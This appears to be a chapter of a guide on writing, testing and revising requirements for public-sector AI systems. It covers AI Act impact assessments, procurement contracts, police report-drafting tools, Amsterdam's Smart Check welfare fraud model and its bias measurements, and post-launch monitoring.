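| Fundamental rights impact assessment, under the AI Act | Before the first use of a listed high-risk system | Identifies the people affected, the possible harms, the human oversight and the complaint procedure |
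| IAMA, a Dutch human rights assessment | Before development, purchase or use, or to evaluate a running system | Discusses the purpose, data, algorithm and affected rights in a mixed team |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | At the start of design and again before launch | Answers a questionnaire that gives the system an impact level |

The benefits agency needs the data protection assessment first, because even a feasibility study uses real benefit applications. If a high risk would remain despite the agency's safeguards, the agency must consult the regulator before starting the study.

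Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to carry out the fundamental rights assessment for most listed systems they deploy. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, they must also describe how long and how often they will use the system, notify the supervisory authority of the results, and update the assessment when the facts change. Under a July 2026 amendment, they may refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

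Canada's questionnaire produces a risk score, and each quarter of the scale corresponds to one impact level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, it deducts 15% from the risk score. A system that scored 58% would drop from level III to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. This gives the department a reason to add safeguards, but also to describe them generously. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that the effect of impact assessments depends on institutions' incentives and on how they carry out the assessments.

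There is little evidence on whether assessments change designs. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilots of the IAMA, known in English as FRAIA. Sceptical participants were positively surprised, and one said that the assessment had revealed things their organisation needed to act on. Some pilots uncovered ethical problems so serious that the team had to take the case back to the people responsible, although the system did not infringe a fundamental right. But these findings rest on participants' feedback, not on a comparison of designs before and after the assessment. The organisations had volunteered, and Utrecht University, which had developed the IAMA, supervised about half of the pilots and co-wrote the report.

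In the pilots, the IAMA could guide the design of a new project, but in a nearly finished one it mainly informed the decision whether to launch. However, an external developer warned of a "catch-22", because nobody can answer many of the questions early in a project. The benefits agency, for instance, can't say how many people an untrained model will wrongly flag. It can instead assess the limits it sets, asking whether 400 wrong flags a year would be acceptable, and repeat the assessment once it has measured the real number.

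Straatman and colleagues also warn of box-ticking. Participants often could not tell when they had answered a question well enough, and a favourable conclusion does not mean a project should go ahead. NL Digital Government has since announced a simpler version with separate guidance and questions that follow Article 27.

A public body can also document a problem and launch anyway. The interview questions in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) include one about why a Dutch municipality deployed a system called Avola without "proper tools" for evaluating and auditing it. To prevent this, the benefits agency should turn every assessment finding into a requirement entry, or have a senior official sign a written reason for rejecting it. An auditor could then compare the specification before and after the assessment to see whether anything changed.

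### Buying from a supplier

Before signing a contract, agencies often ask suppliers to describe their products. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed copies of a fact sheet that American state and local governments use for this. Many suppliers described the intended use clearly, but 21 of the 39 sheets contained no performance results, and 22 contained little or no information about training data. One supplier reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test. In interviews, suppliers said they used the sheets partly to attract customers and worried about revealing sensitive information to competitors.

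The sheets were voluntary and many were public, so Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating them as a starting point for further questions. The benefits agency could also require bidders to supply a confidential technical annex, and could test the product itself.

The contract then has to establish which party is the provider under the AI Act. Under Article 25, even an agency that buys a finished system becomes its provider if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or uses it for a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

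The European Union's 2026 amendments oblige the original supplier to help a customer who becomes the provider in this way. The supplier must hand over sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The agency should look for such an exclusion in the terms of sale before adapting an ordinary office product to check benefit applications.

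For the contract itself, public buyers can use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI. The 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses turn many of the provider's legal duties into promises to the buyer, who can then enforce them without waiting for a regulator. They are voluntary and do not cover matters such as price, acceptance and liability, so the agency has to attach them to an ordinary contract. The 2025 edition also predates the 2026 amendments, and lawyers need to check its references to the Act. The agency might add these terms:

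| Subject | Contract term | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The supplier delivers a working copy, and the agency tests it on data that stay on its own servers. | The agency has to rely on the supplier's figures. |
| Audit | The agency or its auditor may inspect the code and training records within ten working days of asking. | The supplier treats every request as a new negotiation. |
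| Evidence | The supplier keeps each version in working order until the last possible appeal against a decision that used it. | The agency cannot reproduce an old score in court. |
| Poor results in use | The agency may leave without penalty if fewer than 80 of the first 200 investigated flags are right. | The stop rule ends the project, but the payments continue. |
| Exit | The agency receives its data, logs and documentation in a format that another supplier can use. | Leaving costs so much that nobody suggests it. |

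The supplier should earn its fee by passing the test before the system goes into use. The supplier does not fully control the results in use, so claiming damages whenever those results are disappointing would be unfair. The agency bears that risk and needs the right to end the contract.

Suppliers may object that an audit would expose trade secrets. In *Bridges*, the police remained responsible even though the manufacturer had commercial reasons for its refusal. In a 2017 American federal case, teachers in Houston challenged their school district's use of a company's secret formula to decide whom to dismiss. The judge let the case proceed and reasoned that if a secret algorithm makes a fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to drop the policy of using it and leave the trade secret intact.

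The agency can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing in advance who may see what. Its analysts and auditors could inspect the model under a duty of confidentiality, while courts and regulators receive whatever they order the agency to produce. The contract should state that the reasons for an individual decision are never a trade secret.

### Products built on a general language model

These terms are harder to obtain when the supplier builds its product on another company's general language model. The supplier may know little about the training data and may be unable to stop that company from changing the model. The agency therefore has to write its requirements for the configured system, which includes the exact model version, the instructions, the documents the model can access, the automatic checks and the screen that staff use.

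The Dutch police encountered several of these difficulties with Police2Report, a prototype that drafts police reports from transcripts of audio recordings. For *Requirements Elicitation for Prototype-driven AI Engineering*, van Vliet, Westerkamp and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the prototype in nine interviews with people including an interrogator, a legal adviser and an AI safety expert. They collected 23 initial requirements: nine functional, four about performance, eight about other qualities and two constraints. The interviews also established that the system should only advise the officer, who would remain in control of the report.

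The team identified two main barriers. Nobody knew whether a generated report would be legally valid later in the criminal process, and the prototype sent data to outside companies, which the police do not allow. A more capable model would not remove either barrier. The police could discover both by showing people an early version before spending money on improving its writing.

Other requirements were still too vague to test. One was that output be "contextually correct" and meet users' expectations. A classifier's flag is either right or wrong, but officers can write many acceptable reports of the same interview, so testers need a definition of an unacceptable one. They could count facts the model invented, important facts it left out, and statements it attributed to the wrong person.

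The police could require, for example, that two officers compare 300 drafts with the recordings and find no invented fact that could affect the case. Even if they find none, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of drafts checked, which here is 1%. In a force that writes 20,000 reports a year, that could mean 200 reports with such an error.

A fluent and accurate draft may still be the wrong kind of document. Hertfordshire Constabulary tried an AI tool that turned video calls with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. English courts expect these statements to be in the witness's own words, including any swear words the offender used. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found few spelling or grammar mistakes, but the tool wrote in a mainly academic style, used words that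 witnesses would not normally use, and invented some details. The tool helped officers who struggled with writing, but experienced officers wrote better statements without it.

Suppliers prefer to advertise the time their products save. In one fact sheet that Kuehnert and colleagues examined, the supplier promised to cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. But in *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) reported no improvement in speed in a randomised trial of Draft One, a report-writing tool made by the American company Axon. In Hertfordshire, extra quality checks took up part of the time saved. A fit criterion for efficiency should therefore measure the time from the end of the interview to the approval of the report, including corrections.

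Checking is also difficult. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that officers are unlikely to correct transcription errors, because they will not remember the whole conversation and comparing the transcript with the recording takes a long time. The participants in the Dutch project wanted links from the report to the original recording so that officers could replay the relevant words. They also wanted hidden checks on whether the system worked and whether officers used it as intended. A tester should open a sample of the links, since a language model can link a claim to a real source that does not support it.

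The police must also keep the first draft and a record of every change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found in an investigation of Draft One, republished by Techdirt, that it was often impossible to tell whether AI or an officer had written a given part of a report. If a witness disputes a sentence in court, the police need to know who or what wrote it.

An update can make all this testing obsolete. While Walley and Glasspoole-Bird were collecting data on Hertfordshire's tool, its developers produced a completely revised version. The new version may well be better, but the force cannot infer that from tests of the old one. A contract could require 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its instructions, a repeat of the acceptance tests, and the right to return to the previous version if the new one fails.

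Only the model's maker can guarantee that the previous version will remain available. Under the 2026 amendments, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This applies even if the general-purpose model has an open-source licence. A small agency may have little bargaining power with a large AI company, but it can ask bidders to show their written agreement with the model's supplier before it awards the contract.

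The agency can also run a downloadable model on its own servers. Applicants' data then stay inside the agency, and the model changes only when the agency replaces it. But the agency's staff have to secure and maintain the model, and decide when it is too old to use.

Staff may also use a general tool for a task that nobody specified. The Algorithm Register's *Police GPT* (2026) describes an in-house chatbot that Dutch officers have used since May to search internal guidelines, rewrite texts and summarise information. An officer could paste a witness interview into a tool like this and get a draft report without any of the safeguards planned for Police2Report. If the benefits agency gives its caseworkers an office chatbot, one of them may ask it whether an application looks fraudulent. The chatbot's specification should forbid that use, and testers should ask it about invented applications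 to check whether it refuses.

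## Testing and revising requirements once a model exists

Once a supplier delivers a model, the agency can run the tests in its specification. Some results will be disappointing, and caseworkers will notice needs in some outputs that nobody mentioned in the interviews. The agency then has to decide whether to change the model, change the requirement or stop. Amsterdam's welfare department reached this point having set its aims years before it used a model on live applications, while the team that sorted citizens' proposals for Brazil's federal government had written down little in advance.

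### Smart Check's aims and the objection to them

When Amsterdam started designing its Smart Check model in 2019, caseworkers read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which draws on internal documents, lists four aims: to investigate fewer applicants, to reject a higher share of those investigated, to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and to outperform the caseworkers.

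The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that shows how much each input adds to a score. Its 15 inputs included whether the applicant had received benefits before, their total assets and the number of addresses on file. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system, also mentions income and housing. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, a possible proxy for ethnic background. The system flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

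The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

In autumn 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, the Council told the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) covers the consultation, and its project page lists three objections: that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about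 3%.

The developers removed age and other variables, which dealt with part of the first objection. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported the project, because its members felt too strongly about the benefit system and feared another scandal. The officials' best argument was that caseworkers were already investigating many people needlessly, so better screening would mean fewer intrusions. That argument depended on the model screening better, which the city could find out only by testing it. Removing variables could not resolve the objection about proportionality, which would have applied even to an accurate model.

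### A correction that did not last

To measure bias, the city chose the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It reasoned that a needless investigation was the main harm and that all groups should bear it equally. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
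| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants are worse off on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, a conflict that is unavoidable when base rates differ. The city's measure also understates the gap among people who did nothing wrong, because it divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group. The rates in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data did not need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have met the city's standard, but a non-Dutch person who had done nothing wrong would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch person.

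The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few public bodies do, and found that caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

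The developers then tried *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) ÷ share of cases with both

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 past cases concern people with a non-Western nationality, and that 180 of these are labelled "investigation-worthy", as are 330 of the other 700. If nationality and label were unrelated, the overall rate of 51% would apply to the 300, and 153 of them would have the label. Each of the 180 therefore gets a weight of 153 ÷ 180, or 0.85. Non-Western cases without the label get a weight above 1. Western cases get a weight above 1 if they have the label and below 1 if they don't. After weighting, the label is equally common in both groups, so the model is less likely to associate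 nationality with risk.

In Amsterdam, this appeared to work. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications for scrutiny. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew too.

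Ionescu and colleagues examined such side effects in simulations, which they repeated 3,000 times. In one, a minority made up 20% of the population and had the higher rate of the condition that the model looked for. Reweighting reduced the share of the minority that the model flagged from 12.6% to 11.1% and raised the majority's share from 8.5% to about 9%. It also raised the share of true cases that the model missed in the minority from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so anyone checking only accuracy would not have noticed these changes. For one kind of model, the two groups had almost the same rate of missed cases before reweighting, but afterwards the rates differed by 4.3 percentage points, in the opposite direction to the original small gap.

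The simulations were motivated by health care, where the patients a model misses are harmed. In a welfare investigation, the extra flags burden the people who receive them, and this may be hard to defend under the EU case law against equalising groups by treating the better-off group worse. The simulated models also used group membership as an input, unlike Smart Check, and Ionescu and colleagues warn that effects may differ without it. Their advice to compare error rates in every group before and after the correction still applies.

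Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that a model corrected for migration background overall could still discriminate against women with a migration background, or against such women in certain postcodes. He thought such biases would be hard to detect. The city went ahead with a pilot on live applications. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it.

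### What happened in the pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in spring and summer 2023, although sources disagree on the exact dates, and the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, while flagged applications were about as likely to deserve investigation as those chosen by caseworkers. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants.

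Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement over performance may come from the pilot's design. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there was no screening by caseworkers from the same months to compare it with, while Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

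The journalists' evidence is unusually detailed but not fully independent. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists sent code to the city, whose staff ran it on the real data and returned totals. The city could not reproduce its original division into training and test data, and some of its results differed from those in its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had adjusted the figures.

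Both accounts could be right about bias. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, chance alone would produce a gap of 22% or more between the sexes in nearly one pilot in five. If it wrongly flagged a fifth, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one in 20. The gap was therefore a good reason to worry, but only weak evidence that the model treated women worse.

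The increase in investigations is easier to explain. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low, because people who deserved investigation were much more common in the training data than among applicants. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that half of the training cases deserved investigation, that 7% of live applications do, and that the model's scores match the frequencies in its training data. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying these odds by 0.07 ÷ 0.93 adjusts them for live applications and gives 0.096, a probability of about 9%. To flag only applications with a 56% chance of deserving investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

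The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Perhaps the difference between groups was larger in the records of past investigations than among ordinary applicants, so the reweighting overcorrected. Those records had labels only for people caseworkers had chosen to investigate, which could have exaggerated the difference.

### Which requirements failed and which were missing

The city missed its first three aims by the journalists' account, and the fourth with them. As Lighthouse Reports describes them, the aims gave a direction but no amount, so the city still needed several details before it could judge the results:

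| Aim | Result in the pilot | What the city still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate fewer applicants | More investigations | A maximum number of flags, tested on ordinary applications |
| Reject a higher share of those investigated | Almost no change in how often flags were right | A minimum improvement |
| Avoid bias against vulnerable groups | Bias in the opposite direction, or an inconclusive result | A list of groups and the largest acceptable gap |
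| Outperform caseworkers | No clear improvement | Caseworkers screening a random share of the same applications |

The first gap was the easiest to close. The city knew how many training cases had the label and roughly how many people caseworkers flagged, so it could have recalculated the threshold before any applicant was affected. In the terms of the turnstile example, the training data reflected a false domain assumption about how common "investigation-worthy" applications were.

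The list of groups was also incomplete. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children, even though an older Amsterdam scoring system had used parenthood as a risk factor. A requirement to test every group that an earlier system had singled out would have included parents.

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. No test could have established that, whether on 1,600 applications or 16,000. Without a written limit on the gap between groups, no result would have let the officials continue with a clear conscience.

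The requirements did not include the objection from the Participation Council, which had asked whether the city should use personal data in this way at all. No elected official answered that question before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, said afterwards that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling the city considered justified.

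### Whether stopping shows that the process worked

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city council agreed the following April. The project team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

The process arguably worked, and few public bodies have done as much as the city did. It stated what it wanted, measured its caseworkers as well as the model, and looked for bias twice. When it could not meet a condition it considered essential, it ended the project, so Smart Check never entered routine use. It also disclosed enough for outsiders to find problems that its own analysis had missed.

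But the pilot exposed real applicants to needless investigations, partly because of a threshold that somebody could have corrected on paper. The project cost about €500,000 by the city's estimate, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The alderman also explained the decision partly in political terms, saying that other parties would rightly have criticised a pilot with a biased algorithm. No stop rule applied regardless of who was in office, so a less cautious alderman could have seen the same results and granted the extra year.

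The testing therefore worked better than the specification. The city discovered late that the model was not good enough, and it learned less than it could have about why.

Stopping also did not make the treatment of applicants fair, because the city returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials. One answer is that a model repeats its mistakes for everyone it scores, but this doesn't excuse leaving a known bias in place. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times.

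Before the benefits agency starts using the model, it should write down what will happen if it stops using it. If the model fails, caseworkers take over again, and the limits on unequal treatment apply to them from that day. The agency can keep paying for random checks and use some of the money it saves by no longer running the model to find out why caseworkers refer foreign nationals more often.

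### Brazil: finding out what was wanted along the way

Since 2023, Brazilians have sent more than 60,000 proposals to a national participation platform, and ministries have to sort them before they can reply. Ferreira and colleagues followed the development of a program that sorts the proposals by theme from January 2025 to March 2026. They reconstructed its 95 requirements and criteria from 43 project documents, then interviewed six people about them. They counted an item as written down if somebody had stated it in a project issue or meeting note:

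| Kind of requirement or criterion | Found | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| What the software must do | 21 | 13 |
| How well it must do it, and within which limits | 12 | 6 |
| When to accept an output | 23 | 13 |
| How to assess the system | 22 | 6 |
| What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

The team recorded more than half of the functions but none of the reasons for them, partly because no government office had asked for the classifier. The developers proposed it themselves, and AI was not in the official work plan. The government body responsible for the platform approved the idea, but nobody there was assigned to decide who would use the results or to remove obstacles.

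The categories show how an important requirement can emerge without anyone deciding on it. The team first had software group similar proposals, with no fixed list of themes. A dictionary of categories then passed between several people until someone on the business side rejected it as "not at all what I want". The team then adopted a vocabulary that federal offices already used to label their services. The former director of the responsible government body considered it the best one available at the time, but not good. Two interviewees from different organisations each said their own side had suggested the vocabulary.

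With an official vocabulary, the team could train a model on labelled examples and measure how often its output matched the expected label. But a high score would show only that the output was consistent with the government's terms, which the former director described as the language of the administration, not of the citizen. Nobody interviewed reported asking citizens whether the categories made sense to them.

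Other requirements emerged only when people saw results. During the interview, the former director looked at a table of classified proposals and asked whether each could have only one label, since almost every proposal involves several policies. The team had limited the output to two categories for simplicity, although a developer knew that some proposals fitted three or four. When the classifier was connected to the platform, the product team expected three categories with a score for each but received one category with three scores.

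Without an agreed acceptance threshold, nobody could show whether the classifier had succeeded or failed. Managers considered the experts' opinions, the developers' scores, and whether the system was mature enough not to embarrass the platform. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that the trained classifier ever ran in production.

Ferreira, an engineer on the team, also conducted the interviews and did most of the analysis. Colleagues may have been reluctant to criticise the project to him or her, and another researcher might have divided the 95 items differently. A second researcher reviewed the coding of the interviews, which led to 19 changes. The documents came mostly from the developers' side, so government officials may have written down requirements that the study missed. The study found no discussion of whether the classifier worked equally well for different groups of citizens,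 but the interview questions did not cover this.

A misfiled proposal does far less harm than a needless investigation, so the Brazilian team could reasonably learn by trial and error. The benefits agency can do the same with old applications, provided it has the legal basis to use them and no applicant is affected.

### Recording what the outputs reveal

Ferreira and colleagues suggest adding a field called "requirement revealed" to every experiment report. The agency could fill it in whenever someone reacts to an output with surprise or annoyance. Suppose that investigators test a model on last year's applications and notice 30 flags on people who had just moved house. Their new rent differs from the lease on file because the agency has not yet scanned the new lease. The report should describe the output, name the person who noticed the problem, and state which of three things was wrong:

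- The model may have ignored a new lease that was in the file. This is a fault, and the supplier has to correct it.
- The specification may have relied on the assumption that the lease on file is always current. The agency has to scan leases faster or stop relying on them.
- The agency may never have said how to treat people who have just moved. This is a newly discovered requirement, and it needs an owner, a source and a test like any other entry.

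Without a distinction between defects and new requirements, a supplier can charge for fixing its own defect by calling the fix a new requirement, and an agency can refuse to pay for a new requirement by calling it a defect. Ferreira and colleagues warn that some of the changes they observed corrected defects rather than revealing new requirements.

Ferreira and colleagues recommend agreeing early how experts will review a sample, with an explicit threshold and a plan for evaluating the system in use. For the benefits agency, three investigators could each read the same 100 flagged files before the acceptance test, without seeing one another's answers. The agency would decide beforehand how many flags at least two of them must consider reasonable. It should also include some unflagged files, because reviewing only flagged files cannot reveal cases the model misses.

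### Separating fixed limits from adjustable targets

If everything in the specification can change, the supplier has nothing to aim at. If nothing can, the agency will have to ignore its own document as soon as it learns something. It should therefore decide in advance which entries can change and who may change them:

| Entry | Who may change it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on discrimination | Nobody in the agency | Only a change in the law |
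| No use of location | The director | A public decision with reasons |
| At least 40% of flags are right | The director, with advice from the lawyers | Never between a failed test and its repetition |
| Target of 50% | The head of investigations | Only within the range the agency set in advance |
| At most 800 flags | The head of investigations | A change in the number of investigators |
| The score at which the system flags an application | The supplier proposes, the agency approves | All tests repeated at the new threshold |

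The lawyers' interpretation of a duty is easier to revise than a fixed limit but harder to revise than an adjustable target. They may have to change it after a court judgment or because they discover that their first reading was wrong. But a project manager should not be able to ask for a more convenient reading because the model has failed.

Every change then goes into a log, which should record the original value as well as the previous and new ones. Otherwise a target could slip from 50% to 48%, then to 46%, and each step would look small to someone who saw only the latest change. The log should also record which test results people knew when they proposed the change, so that an auditor can tell whether a limit moved before or after the model missed it.

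### Telling a revision from a lower bar

Suppose a clearer form reduces the number of applications with a material error from 700 a year to 500. The agency's specification requires the model to find 400 errors, which was 57% of the old total, but it also states that this target depends on the number of errors. The agency therefore lowers the target to about 286, the same share of 500. This revision is legitimate because the reason for it lies outside the model, the agency foresaw it, and a model that finds only 270 errors would still fail.

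The agency must also check how the new number affects its other limits. When the model had to find at least 400 errors with at most 800 flags, at least half of the flags had to be correct. If the agency changes only the first number, to 286, a model could meet both limits with 286 correct flags out of 800, a precision of 36%. To keep the minimum precision at 50%, the agency has to reduce the maximum number of flags to 572.

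The existing model would probably fail this test. If it still finds 57% of errors and wrongly flags the same share of sound applications as before, it will produce about 286 correct flags and 409 wrong ones, a precision of 41%. A manager could not justify lowering the target to 41% by pointing out that the form has changed and the model is as good as before. The target protects applicants, and a needless investigation is no less of a burden to them when errors are rarer. The agency may still accept 41%, which is above its minimum, but it has to present this as a decision to accept more needless investigations for each error found.

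When an agency wants to change a requirement after a model fails a test, it can ask whether it would have made the same change if the model had passed. Amsterdam could have answered yes for its threshold, because the mismatch with the training data existed regardless of the pilot's results. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of people investigated, and a new test could then have shown whether the bias remained. Switching to another fairness measure after the pilot would have been much harder to defend, because people would already have known which groups came out better on each measure. If a team discovers that it chose the wrong measure, it should publish the results on both measures and test the model on new applications.

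The request for 12 more months could have been a reasonable revision, provided the team named the fault it wanted to correct, kept the original limits and agreed to a final test. With an open-ended extension, the team could have kept trying corrections until a test happened to look good.

Revisions that make the specification stricter need checking too. If the agency demands a smaller gap between foreign nationals and citizens, the supplier may meet the demand in a way that disadvantages parents, as happened in Amsterdam. Tightening a limit mid-contract also changes what the supplier must deliver, so the agency may have to pay for the change.

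The person who approves a change to a requirement should not be the one whose project would end without it. In a small agency, the only other person able to approve it may be the director, who announced the project and so also has a stake in it. In that case, an auditor or a neighbouring agency could review the log twice a year and publish a short opinion on any limit that has become easier to meet.

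### Testing again after launch

A model that passed its tests can become unacceptable without any change to its code. The Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check included a commitment to monitor the pilot closely, and that monitoring revealed the problems. It also described the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. These claims came from tests before the pilot and were still in the entry in September 2025, two years after the model went out of use. The agency should put a date and version number on every claim it publishes and correct the claim when later results contradict it.

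Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, describes monitoring after release and keeping documentation up to date as continuing obligations. A deployer that has reason to believe the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, the European Commission proposed replacing a uniform monitoring plan with guidance in the 2026 amendments. The agency would therefore be unwise to wait for a template.

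The agency can count flags every month, but it learns whether they were right only after the investigations end. At 800 flags a year, it should expect about 67 a month, and chance alone would take the number below 51 or above 83 only about once in two years. If a month falls outside that range, the agency should look for a cause, such as a new form or a fault in the scanning software. It can also track how many fields are blank, how many applications come from each group and how often caseworkers dismiss flags. All these measures can reveal a change early, but they can't show that the model is right.

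Other changes are known in advance, and the agency can schedule tests for them:

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A higher savings limit means that some old errors would now be correct | The labels first, then every requirement on the relabelled applications |
| Applicants | More self-employed people become eligible | Precision and wrong flags for the new group, and the share of all applications with an error |
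| Model | The supplier retrains it, reweights the data or moves the threshold | The whole acceptance test, with error rates for every listed group before and after |
| Procedure | Payments now stop during an investigation | The relative cost of errors, the threshold and the impact assessment |

When testing a new version of the model, the agency should compare which applications each version flags as well as how many. Suppose that the old and new versions each flag 800 of last year's applications, but only 600 are the same. Investigators should read a sample of the 200 that only the old version flagged and a sample of the 200 that only the new one flagged, because the model could start to flag a group it did not flag before while its average precision stays the same. The agency can then run both versions side by side for a few weeks without showing caseworkers the new version's flags.

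The AI Act gives providers a reason to plan changes to a system in advance. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee it in its initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. A provider that has documented when it will retrain the model, on which data and within which limits may therefore avoid repeating the formal assessment each time. It still has to show that the new version meets those limits.

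The agency should also name an official who can switch off the model the same day monitoring finds a problem, without asking the supplier or the project manager. It could also let permission to use the model expire after 12 months unless the director renews it in writing, with the latest error rates, the change log and any unresolved objections attached. If nobody has collected this information, the permission ends and caseworkers go back to screening applications themselves.
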